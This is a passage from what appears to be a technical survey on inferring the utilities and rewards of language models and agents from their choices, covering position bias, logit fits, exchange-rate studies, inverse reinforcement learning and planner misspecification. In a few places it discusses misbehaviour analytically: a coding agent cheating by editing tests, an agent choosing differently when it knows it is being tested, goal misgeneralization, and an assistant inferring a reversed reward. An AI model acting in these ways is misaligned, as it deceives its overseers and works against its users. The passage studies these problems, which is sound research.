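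Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02 on reflexivity, meaning they picked the same label about 99% of the time or more even though both labels described the same portfolio. This bias does no harm on its own, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. It matters if the bias also determines choices between different portfolios.

The IIA scores are harder to interpret. The index equals 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds change when the third portfolio is added to the menu. A 15-fold change would produce Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122, and a 17% change would produce Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920. But the index also depends on κ, so Llama's higher score doesn't show that its preferences are more stable.

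Part of what looks like instability in a model's choices is just a lower level of noise, or a higher κ. Suppose an irrelevant third option changes the utility gap between a and b by 10% in two models. If the gap is 2 score units in the first model, its log odds change by 0.2 and its IIA score is 0.90. If the gap is 20 units in the second, its log odds change by 2 and its IIA score is 0.24. Gemma's κ is almost 40 times Llama's, and the three models with the smallest κ have three of the four best IIA scores. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a κ of 1, 2 and 4, their IIA scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50.

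### Risk aversion depends on the wording

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. Because V is linear in β, a higher β always makes the riskier portfolio less attractive, so this model avoids the earlier problem of two levels of risk aversion fitting the same choices.

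All twelve models came out risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. One way to interpret β is to calculate the return that a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30% would need to be as good as one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%. The table shows the return implied by the fitted β for four of the open models, with three wordings of the question.

| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Reworded sentences |
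|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.5% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 17.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In the original wording, Ministral is by far the most cautious of the twelve models and Qwen 3 8B is the least. In the other two wordings, Ministral is about as cautious as Gemma. Llama goes from quite cautious to almost indifferent to risk when the same numbers appear in a compact layout. It seems fair to speak of the model's risk attitude for Gemma and Qwen, at least in this kind of question, but the estimates for Llama and Ministral describe the model together with a particular prompt.

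Buchanan and Foster also checked whether their method can recover a preference they had trained into a model. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on portfolio questions toward a β of 0.0001 and another toward 0.0045, then measured β on new questions. The measured values, 0.000087 and 0.00456, are close to the targets but fall slightly outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper states that they fall inside. So the method works when a stable utility exists, and developers can train one into a model, at least for portfolios.

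The trained models also did well on the six checks, with reflexivity above 0.98, but their training had directly penalized failures on most of these checks. Models trained with an earlier, simpler objective matched the target utilities on pairs just as closely but scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on IIA. So a utility function can describe a model's pairwise choices almost perfectly and still mispredict the odds between two options when a third is added.

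### When the model reasons first

The simple logit formula no longer follows when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The final answer is still a logit choice given the text that precedes it, but that text differs from one run to the next. The overall frequency is an average over reasoning traces:

P(a over b) = Σ P(trace) × P(a over b, given the trace).

Suppose a model chooses between a stock fund and a bond fund. Half of its traces focus on growth and end with the stock fund, and the other half focus on safety and end with the bond fund. If the researcher adds a second, nearly identical bond fund, the growth traces still end with the stock fund, while the safety traces split evenly between the two bond funds. The shares go from 50–50 to 50–25–25, as in the example of the red and blue buses. The odds of choosing the stock fund over the first bond fund double, so IIA fails,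 even though the last step of every trace is a perfect logit choice.

Temperature is also no longer a simple noise scale, since it now affects every word of the reasoning. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the first word is "growth" with probability 40%, which leads to the stock fund, and "safety" with 35% or "caution" with 25%, which both lead to the bond fund. The model then picks the bond fund 60% of the time. At 0.25, it picks the stock fund 58% of the time, and near zero it almost always does, because "growth" is the most likely single word. By contrast, when the model gives a single-token answer to a fixed prompt, changing the temperature can never reverse the majority between two options.

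If the mix of traces were the same on every menu, the choices would fit a random utility model, specifically a mixed logit with one set of utilities per trace. But the content of the traces usually depends on the options offered. Adding a very risky third fund could lead to more traces that focus on safety and so raise the bond fund's share, which is impossible under any random utility model.

In a small test by Buchanan and Foster, letting four of the open models explain their reasoning before answering did not make their choices more neutral. The estimated κ rose in all four, so the answers became more decisive, while risk aversion fell in two and rose in two. Position bias grew in absolute terms in all four. Dividing the bias by κ cancels the noise scale and expresses the bias in units of return. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B's bias toward the first option was equivalent to 4.5 percentage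 points of extra return without reasoning and 14 points with it. Qwen 3 8B's bias changed from 1 point toward the first option to 2 points toward the second.

These models are small, and reasoning was not the main focus of their training, so newer ones may do better. A researcher can find the source of the variation by saving a set of reasoning traces and sampling the final answer several times from each. If each trace nearly always leads to the same answer, the token scores at the end reflect a decision the model has already written down, and the variation comes from the reasoning.

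### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Portfolios come with two numbers that a utility formula can use. Mazeika and colleagues had no such formula for "You receive a kayak" or "An asteroid impacts Earth", so they gave every outcome its own utility. They also gave it its own variance. In their version of Thurstone's model, the noise is independent and normal, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b))),

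where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² its variance, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If each option has its own variance, a utility model of three options has more unknowns than there are choice frequencies to fit. With 500 options, there are 998 unknowns after fixing the zero and unit, but 124,750 possible pairs, so the data can contradict the utility model. The researchers asked about only some of these pairs. They started with a random selection, fitted the utility model, and then added pairs whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and the language model had to answer "A" or "B".

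As models became more capable, the fitted utilities predicted more of the held-out choices, the models favored one outcome more decisively, and majority cycles became rarer, dropping below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. If every majority were a coin flip, a quarter of triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) found even fewer cycles in GPT-5.1. Across comparisons of 144 teaching scenarios, 99.78% of sampled triples were transitive, and the fitted utilities predicted the majority choice for 92.8% of pairs.

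Some of this coherence comes from the choice of options. For each of 48 teaching principles, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. A model could always prefer following to neutral and neutral to contradicting, but flip a coin once for each pair of scenarios of the same type. Its preferences could form a cycle only among three scenarios of the same type, so it would be transitive in 97.3% of triples despite having only three levels of preference. GPT-5.1 beat that figure, so it makes finer distinctions, but 97.3% is a more useful baseline than 75%. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* likewise range from receiving $500,000 to global devastation, so any model that can tell good news from bad will compare many of them consistently.

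Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches the majority choice, so high accuracy supports the fitted ranking of outcomes but not the distances between them. Lotteries give better evidence about distances. The researchers asked models about gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that the fitted utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models. The fitted utilities are inferred from choice noise, and the theory of choice under risk predicts that they will equal those averages, so agreement is a check on the noise assumption. The check is fairly weak, though, because any sensible chooser places a gamble between its best and worst outcomes.

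Mazeika and colleagues' best-known results are exchange rates. They had GPT-4o choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In principle, such a rate can be found from a ranking alone, because it is the number at which the model stops favoring one side. But the researchers calculated it from fitted curves of the form U(N) = a × ln N + b, so small errors in utility become large errors in the rate. If a is 0.5, an error of 0.35 in the utility gap doubles or halves the rate.

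Checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini suggest that the overall pattern is stable. Utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in labels, punctuation and question wording, and also when the question followed a long software engineering task. But these correlations depend mostly on the large differences between outcomes. They can stay high even if the model changes its choices between outcomes of similar utility, which are the choices that determine an exchange rate.

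Researchers have also started to use this fit to measure damage. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on invented documents meant to give them new beliefs and habits, then fitted utilities to their choices among 500 items. In Qwen3-14B, the average fitted majority per pair fell from 83% to 67%. Nutter and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of coherent preferences, but it could also reflect more position bias, since averaging over both orders moves position-driven choices toward 50%.

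### Does picking "A" twice mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever way the two options are ordered, and they argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000, and it chose $10,000 over a car in both orders, but between a car and $3,000 it picked whichever came first. When their preferences were weak, GPT-4o leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned toward B. Counting pairs where the choice depended on order as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. Autenrieth adopts the same interpretation without testing it.

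The portfolio study supports part of this, namely that position decides choices mostly when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after the two portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those designed to be nearly equal in value.

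But the model may slightly prefer one option even when position decides its choice. The other explanation is that position adds a fixed amount to the first option's score, and so decides the choice whenever the two options' scores differ by less than that amount. This also predicts the results for the car, the pattern in the portfolio study, and the improvement from averaging over both orders, because averaging cancels the bias.

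The car example suggests position bias rather than indifference. Suppose GPT-4o also picks whichever option comes first when offered a car or $4,000, as seems likely. If that means indifference, the car is worth exactly $3,000 to the model and also exactly $4,000, yet the model would surely take $4,000 over $3,000. Position bias can explain both results, because the car could be worth $3,600 to the model while the bias hides its preference for the car over $3,000 and for $4,000 over the car.

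If the bias were a learned signal for indifference, it should also be reasonably constant, and for some models it is not. In one set of portfolio questions, Qwen 3 8B leaned toward the first option by 0.3 score units. Buchanan and Foster drew ten other sets at random from the same range of portfolios, and in those it leaned toward the second option by about 1.0. And if Llama's bias after reasoning expressed indifference, the model would have to be indifferent to differences worth up to 14 percentage points of return.

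The fitted utilities depend on which explanation is right. Suppose position adds 3 to the score of the first option. If the answers from both orders are pooled, true gaps of 1 and 5 give choice frequencies of 55% and 94%, which the logit formula turns into gaps of 0.2 and 2.8. The second gap then looks 14 times as large as the first instead of 5 times. Pooling preserves the ranking and keeps equal options at 50%, but it shrinks small gaps by a much larger proportion than large ones. In open models, a researcher can avoid this by averaging the score gaps from the two orders instead of the answers.

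### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues fit a single utility function to each model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that this is a mistake, because a model may contain several consistent rankings. The study tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. They compared every pair of items in four wordings and both orders.

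The test measures how far choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a should beat c at least 80% of the time but does so only 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over all triples and compared it with simulated data in which the choice frequency depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates. The observed shortfall was larger in nearly every case. Within single combinations of wording and order, the typical excess over the simulated shortfall ranged from 0.02 points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on pedestrians. The smallest excesses call for some caution because win rates only approximately track the underlying utilities, even under equal noise.

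The study's data rule out only random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise. Its conclusion that no random utility model can explain the data is too broad, because the mixture it proposes instead is itself a random utility model. The test is also not evidence against the model in *Utility Engineering*, whose unequal variances can produce the same violations.

Under normal noise, majorities always follow a single ranking, even if the variances differ or the noise is correlated, so they can't form a cycle. The study shows one cycle: GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations of moderate stochastic transitivity would also rule out independent normal noise with unequal variances. The study doesn't report how common either kind of violation is, so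 single rankings could predict most majorities while equal-noise models fail almost everywhere.

Some of the violations may come from how the study asked its questions. The study checks for position bias by analyzing each order separately, which doesn't remove the bias. For example, suppose a's true utility is 1 higher than b's, b's is 1.5 higher than c's, the first item listed gets a bonus of 1, and the fixed order is c, a, b. Then a beats b 88% of the time and b beats c 62% of the time, but a beats c only 82% of the time, which violates the condition. Pooling both orders would be a better check, because a constant bonus then has the same effect as changing the link function for every pair in the same way. The pooled data also showed violations, so a constant position bias can't fully explain them.

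The labels are harder to rule out as a source of error. In the published procedure, each pair of items gets two random letters and keeps them through every wording, order and repetition. If a model tends to choose K over Q, this shifts the choice frequency for that pair alone, and averaging over orders does not remove the shift. Such shifts could create cycles among items that the model ranks close together. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they tried random labels, so the effect may be small, but the study did not test for it.

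The researchers modeled the supposed rankings by fitting a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and rate of random guessing. They summarized the result as an effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 2 if two components split it equally.

| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
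| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

The single component for Gemma 4 31B on pedestrians favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, much like the component that accounts for 59% of human answers. A second human component, which accounts for 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives instead. The two components of Gemma 3 12B match neither pattern.

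The larger counts are less reliable. The researchers simulated data from their own mixture model and checked whether the fit recovered what they had put in. The fit worked well with up to three components but got worse with five, especially for the rarer components. It also failed when many components had similar scores or when guessing dominated. The highest counts in the table are close to the maximum of five. Since pairwise choices alone can't identify a mixture of rankings, the estimated number of components depends on the assumed logistic form and on prior assumptions about the scores.

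As a partial check, the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and tested how well the mixture predicted them. In most cases, it did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and pedestrians. They were small or absent for cities, although the fit had found at least two components there in four of the seven models. At least some of those components do little to predict how a model will answer new questions.

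It is also unclear what would switch a model from one ranking to another. If a model answers without reasoning, its token scores are identical each time it sees the same prompt, so nothing can switch between repetitions. Any violation within a fixed prompt format must come from scores that change with the pair on offer. The components could then correspond to different wordings or orders, and a researcher could check this by fitting each wording separately. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 14B could switch rankings between runs, and its reasoning traces might show how. The researchers suggest examining these traces to validate their components but have not yet done so.

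A model's choices can fit several rankings without the model having several sets of values. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main component ranks it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. The researchers call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. The same fit would look like a conflict of values if the question had been which city the model would rather save.

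## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

The methods described so far treat each choice separately. But a coding agent makes a long series of choices, and it may take one action only because of what that action makes possible later. If the agent runs tests before submitting its work, running tests might be one of its goals, or its only goal might be to submit code that works.

Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It picks an action, receives a reward (a number for how good the step was by the agent's own standards) and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.8, a reward counts 80% as much one step from now as it does now, and 64% as much two steps from now. A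 policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind an observed policy, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a cost function from optimal behavior. A perfectly optimal agent's behavior reveals very little about its reward, because any behavior is optimal under a constant reward, just as any choice is optimal under a constant utility function in the budget tests.

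### A logit model over long-run values

Noise helps here, as it does with single choices. In the standard noisy-planning model, often called Boltzmann rationality, the agent picks action a in state s with probability

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over every available action b and λ is the noise scale. Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state).

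The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. In the numerical examples below, the agent expects to act optimally from the next step on, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). Cao and colleagues use a variant in which the agent also gets a bonus for randomizing, but the same ambiguities arise.

This is the logit model again, with actions as the options and their long-run values as the utilities. The log odds between two actions therefore equal the difference in their long-run values divided by the noise scale. But they don't determine how much of that difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards and only n(k − 1) independent choice frequencies, which leaves one unknown number per state.

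### Two rewards that fit the same behavior

Suppose a coding agent starts with untested code. It can submit the code, which ends the task, or run the tests, which leaves it with tested code. It can then submit the tested code or pass it to a reviewer, and either action ends the task. The discount factor is 0.8 and the noise scale is 1.

| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Submit untested code | 2 | 2 |
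| Run the tests | −1 | 3 |
| Submit tested code | 5 | 0 |
| Pass tested code to a reviewer | 4 | −1 |

Under reward A, running the tests has a negative immediate reward but leads to a larger positive reward later. Its long-run value is −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, which is 1 more than the value of submitting at once, so the agent runs the tests 73% of the time. Under reward B, running the tests is rewarding in itself and submitting the tested code is worth nothing. The long-run value of running the tests is 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the agent again runs them 73% of the time. Once it has tested code, it submits 73% of the time under either reward.

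Potential-based shaping turns reward A into reward B. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here tested code has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of zero. Shaping therefore raises the reward for running the tests by 0.8 × 5 = 4 and lowers the reward for each of the two actions on tested code by 5.

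Over a whole task, almost all the added terms cancel, because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, equally discounted, when it leaves. Only the potential of the first state remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. Shaping therefore changes the value of every plan by the same amount and does not change the agent's choices.

Cao and colleagues prove that in their version of the model, every reward that fits the policy has the form

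r(s, a) = λ log P(a in s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state).

For any choice of V, exactly one reward fits the behavior. Setting V to zero everywhere gives an agent that never looks beyond the current step, so we can't even tell from the behavior whether the agent plans ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the agent doesn't.

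The two rewards predict different behavior once the environment changes. Suppose the test server breaks, so that running the tests uses up the remaining time and ends the task. Under reward A, running the tests is now worth −1, which is 3 less than submitting at once, so the agent runs them 4.7% of the time. Under reward B, running the tests is still worth 3, and the agent still runs them 73% of the time.

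This forecast assumes that reward B gives 3 for running the tests, whatever happens next. If reward B instead gave 3 for reaching tested code and −1 for a run that ends the task, it would predict the same behavior as reward A here too. Data from before the server broke can't distinguish the two versions of reward B, because running the tests always led to tested code then.

### The same problem in economics

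Economists ran into this ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people whose current choices affect their later options. In a well-known 1987 application, John Rust modeled a maintenance manager who decided each month whether to replace the engines of a city's buses. Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone cannot determine both the reward and the discount factor in such models. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that, in the stationary case, a researcher has to fix the noise distribution, the discount factor, and the reward for one reference action in every state. The choice frequencies then determine all the other rewards.

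The convention of fixing the reward for a reference action can produce bad forecasts. Suppose reward A is correct and an economist sets the reward for submitting at zero, for both tested and untested code. Tested code then has a value of zero, so the economist infers that running the tests is itself worth 1, when the true reward for running them is −1. The inferred rewards fit the original data perfectly, but they wrongly predict that the agent will keep running the tests 73% of the time after the server breaks.

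Data from a population have the mixture problem as well as this one. Caradonna and Turansick extend their result about swapping parts of rankings to dynamic discrete choice. They also prove that in one logit model of habit formation, overall choice frequencies don't identify the parameters.

### Changing the environment

Data from a second environment can often help identify the reward when more data from the first can't. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior in two environments identifies its reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in both and the environments differ enough in their discount factors or in where actions lead. The data can also come from two agents that share a reward, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

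Suppose someone starts canceling half of all unfinished tasks after each step, which lowers the coding agent's discount factor from 0.8 to 0.4. Under reward A, running the tests is now worth −1 + 0.4 × 5 = 1, and the agent runs them 27% of the time. Under reward B, it still runs them 73% of the time.

A researcher who sees the figure fall to 27% can solve for the reward. Let x be the value of tested code, and let y be the immediate reward for running the tests minus the reward for submitting at once. The log odds of running the tests are 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second, so

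y + 0.8x = 1 and y + 0.4x = −1.

The solution is x = 5 and y = −3, as in reward A. The only unknown left in the first step is a bonus the agent would get for starting with untested code, whatever it did next.

The two environments' discount factors have to differ enough that the difference in log odds is large compared with its standard error. If the second discount factor were 0.79, the log odds would differ by only 0.05. With 4,000 trials in each environment, the standard error of that difference would also be about 0.05, so the researcher would estimate the value of tested code as 5, plus or minus 5.

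A deadline can help identify an agent's rewards, just as a second environment can. Nothing follows the last step, so the researcher can infer immediate rewards from the log odds of the agent's choices there, then work backward. Cao and colleagues show that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the researcher knows the reward for the final state, and the agent can reach every state by sufficiently varied routes. An AI agent with a fixed allowance of tool calls could supply such data if it knows how many remain.

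One environment can be enough to infer the reward if the reward depends only on the state and each action's result is certain. The log odds between two actions then give the difference in value between the states they lead to, and chains of these comparisons may connect all the states. But assuming that the reward depends only on the state would exclude both rewards in the coding example, since each also depends on the action taken on the code. This assumption usually leads to more equations than unknowns, so the data can contradict it.

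Other agents can also be part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it with logit noise. One application is planning ranger patrols against poachers. Suppose rangers guard a site half the time. A poacher who gains 4 there when it is unguarded and loses 2 when it is guarded expects a reward of 1. A poacher who gains 2 when it is unguarded and loses nothing when it is guarded also expects 1. If staying home is worth zero, both go to the site 73% of the time. Guarding it 90% of the time would distinguish them, because the first poacher would then go 20% of the time and the second 55%.

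Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method can guarantee the leader a good strategy from the follower's responses to one fixed strategy, however many responses are observed. Their method chooses strategies that will be informative about the follower. The leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions.

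### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

These results assume that the researcher knows the planner, the procedure by which the agent turns its reward into actions. In the noisy-planning model, the planner includes the noise, the discount factor and where the agent expects each action to lead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed planner is slightly wrong.

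The error ranges from 0, where the true and inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, has an error of 0.5 against any reward that ranks some policies above others.

A wrong noise scale does no harm by this measure, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number. Errors in the discount factor or in the assumed results of actions are much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest such errors can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which is no better than a constant reward. They describe two rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly unrelated, which is slightly overstated. By their formula, that distance corresponds to an angle of 60° between the normalized rewards, while unrelated rewards would be at 90°, a distance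 of 0.71.

This can happen when large negative and positive rewards nearly cancel. Suppose the coding agent's reward is −799 for running the tests, 1,000 for submitting tested code, and 2 for submitting untested code. With a discount factor of 0.8, running the tests has a long-run value of 1, so the agent does it 27% of the time. A researcher who knows the other two rewards but assumes a discount factor of 0.79 will infer that the reward for running the tests is −789. At the true discount factor, this estimate gives running the tests a long-run value of 11 instead of 1, far above the value of 2 for submitting untested code. With reward A, where the reward for submitting tested code is only 5, the same mistake would change the estimate by 0.05.

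Small errors in the observed frequencies can also reverse the inferred preferences. An agent whose preferences are weak compared with its noise might pick one action 51% of the time, while an agent with the opposite preferences picks it 49% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any planner that responds continuously to the reward, two rewards with almost opposite rankings can produce arbitrarily similar policies.

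These are worst-case results, because a single bad pair of rewards counts as a failure under the paper's definition. As the paper acknowledges, inference might still work for most rewards, and ruling out implausible rewards in advance could give better guarantees. The theorems don't show how large the errors usually are, but they do mean that a good fit, even with a nearly correct planner, doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward.

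### When the planner is unknown

A wrong noise scale is harmless only if its sign is right. In a single choice with a logistic link, write the probability of choosing a over b as

P(a over b) = σ(β × (v(a) − v(b))),

where β is a rationality parameter, equal to one over the noise scale. If the chooser picks a 73% of the time, β could be 1 and a could be better by 1. Or β could be −1 and a could be worse by 1, which would describe a chooser that usually picks the option it likes less. Reversing all the utilities and the sign of β leaves every product, and so every choice frequency, unchanged. With an unknown noise distribution, a researcher could be wrong about which of two options is better. Here the whole utility function can be upside down even though the link is known.

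Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize this to any planner. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence is the agent's policy. Suppose the observer knows all of it, including what the agent would do in every possible situation. Watching the agent in more environments then adds nothing.
2. An explanation is a planner and a reward that together produce the policy. Every reward has at least one planner that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and follow the observed policy regardless.
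3. Observers might therefore prefer the simplest explanation, the one that the shortest computer program can write down.
4. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy.
5. Several absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest available.
6. The explanation that people would call correct is probably more complex, because it also has to say which actions are mistakes.

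The absurd explanations take little extra code once the policy is written down:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | Zero for everything | It wants nothing |
| Maximizes immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Minimizes immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It gets the worst available result at every step |

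Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it in the correct explanation gives a second explanation that fits the behavior equally well. The second takes only a few more symbols to write down, so simplicity isn't a reason to prefer either one. An assistant that inferred the reversed reward would work as hard as it could against the person it was meant to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the sixth premise but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for something. A correct account of someone's preferences would have to include the strength of this effect for wine and for chocolate. People from different cultures also disagree about which behavior is irrational, so the policy doesn't seem to determine this.

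The main conclusion holds even without that premise, because a correct explanation as simple as the policy would only tie with the absurd ones. The argument is more vulnerable to the choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. It needs a language in which operations like reversing a reward are short, but that is true of ordinary languages. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help identify the correct explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three explanations in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that combinations of them would still meet this requirement.

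### What would narrow down the planner

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. Researchers also need such assumptions to infer rewards.

The mildest assumption is that the agent does better than random by its own standards. In the single-choice example this forces β to be positive, so a chooser that picks option a 73% of the time must prefer a. It also rules out the first and third explanations in the table, but not the second, since an agent that wants to do exactly what it does is perfectly rational. An agent can also do better than random overall and still be reliably wrong in some situations. If a coding agent always forgets to run the tests on long tasks, a researcher who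 assumes noisy rationality everywhere may infer that it prefers to submit long programs untested.

Researchers can also study the planner directly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches: adding known biases to the model by hand and learning the planner from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took the first approach in 2015, inferring people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning.

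Learning the planner is easiest on tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. For example, the researcher could give the coding agent 2 points for submitting untested code and 5 for submitting tested code, and deduct 1 point for running the tests. If one point equals one noise scale, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 will run the tests 73% of the time, and one with a discount factor of 0.4 will run them 27% of the time. The researcher can then use the measured discount factor on tasks where the reward is unknown. This works only if the agent is trying to earn the points and plans the same way on both kinds of task. Neither is certain for an AI system, which may treat a scored exercise differently from ordinary work.

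Researchers also know how developers built and trained an AI system, which gives them evidence about its goals that they lack with people. The training reward is a natural first guess at what the agent wants. But in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt its training reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" fit the training behavior equally well, much like rewards A and B. Levine says that a theory able to predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

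Evidence from inside the system could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on her cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may believe, based on Bob's confidence, that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

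If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. This also answers part of the argument from simplicity, because the shortest program for a policy may contain a recognizable planner and reward, even though the absurd explanations treat that program as a single block of code. But reading the program requires knowing what its variables represent, and a neural network's variables aren't labeled.

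### Applying this to language models

Inverse reinforcement learning fits language models neatly as mathematics, but applying it to them is not very informative. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, with a certain result. For an open model, the researcher can read the policy exactly from the token probabilities.

Suppose there is no discounting, the noise scale is 1 and a finished answer has no further value. If we apply Cao and colleagues' formula to every token and add up the rewards, the values of all the unfinished texts cancel. What remains is

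total reward of an answer = log(probability of the answer) + a constant for the prompt.

An answer 2.7 times as likely as another therefore has a total reward that is higher by 1. The probabilities don't determine how that total is divided among the tokens, since shaping can move reward from one token to another.

As with the logit formula for single-token answers, a perfect fit isn't evidence that the model wants anything. The recovered reward is close to the one in the second absurd explanation, in which the agent wants to do exactly what it does. The formula assigns a high reward to a common phrase even if the model produces it only because it appeared often in training.

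A more informative experiment would give the model tools and change what its actions lead to. A researcher could run copies of a coding agent from the same saved state, some with a working test server and some with a broken one, so that running the tests no longer leads to tested code. If the agent stops running the tests when the server is broken, that supports something like reward A. If it keeps running them despite knowing the server is broken, that supports reward B.

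## Beliefs, test settings and the step from utility to goal

Suppose a researcher offers a coding agent hundreds of choices and finds a single utility function that fits them. In that function, honest work ranks above cheating by editing the tests. The researcher would like to conclude that honesty is one of the agent's goals, which it would pursue even when nobody is offering it options. That conclusion needs three premises besides the good fit:

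1. The agent expects each option to lead to the outcomes that the researcher has in mind.
2. It would choose the same way if nobody were testing it.
3. The utility that fits its choices also drives the rest of its behavior.

### Trading beliefs against utilities

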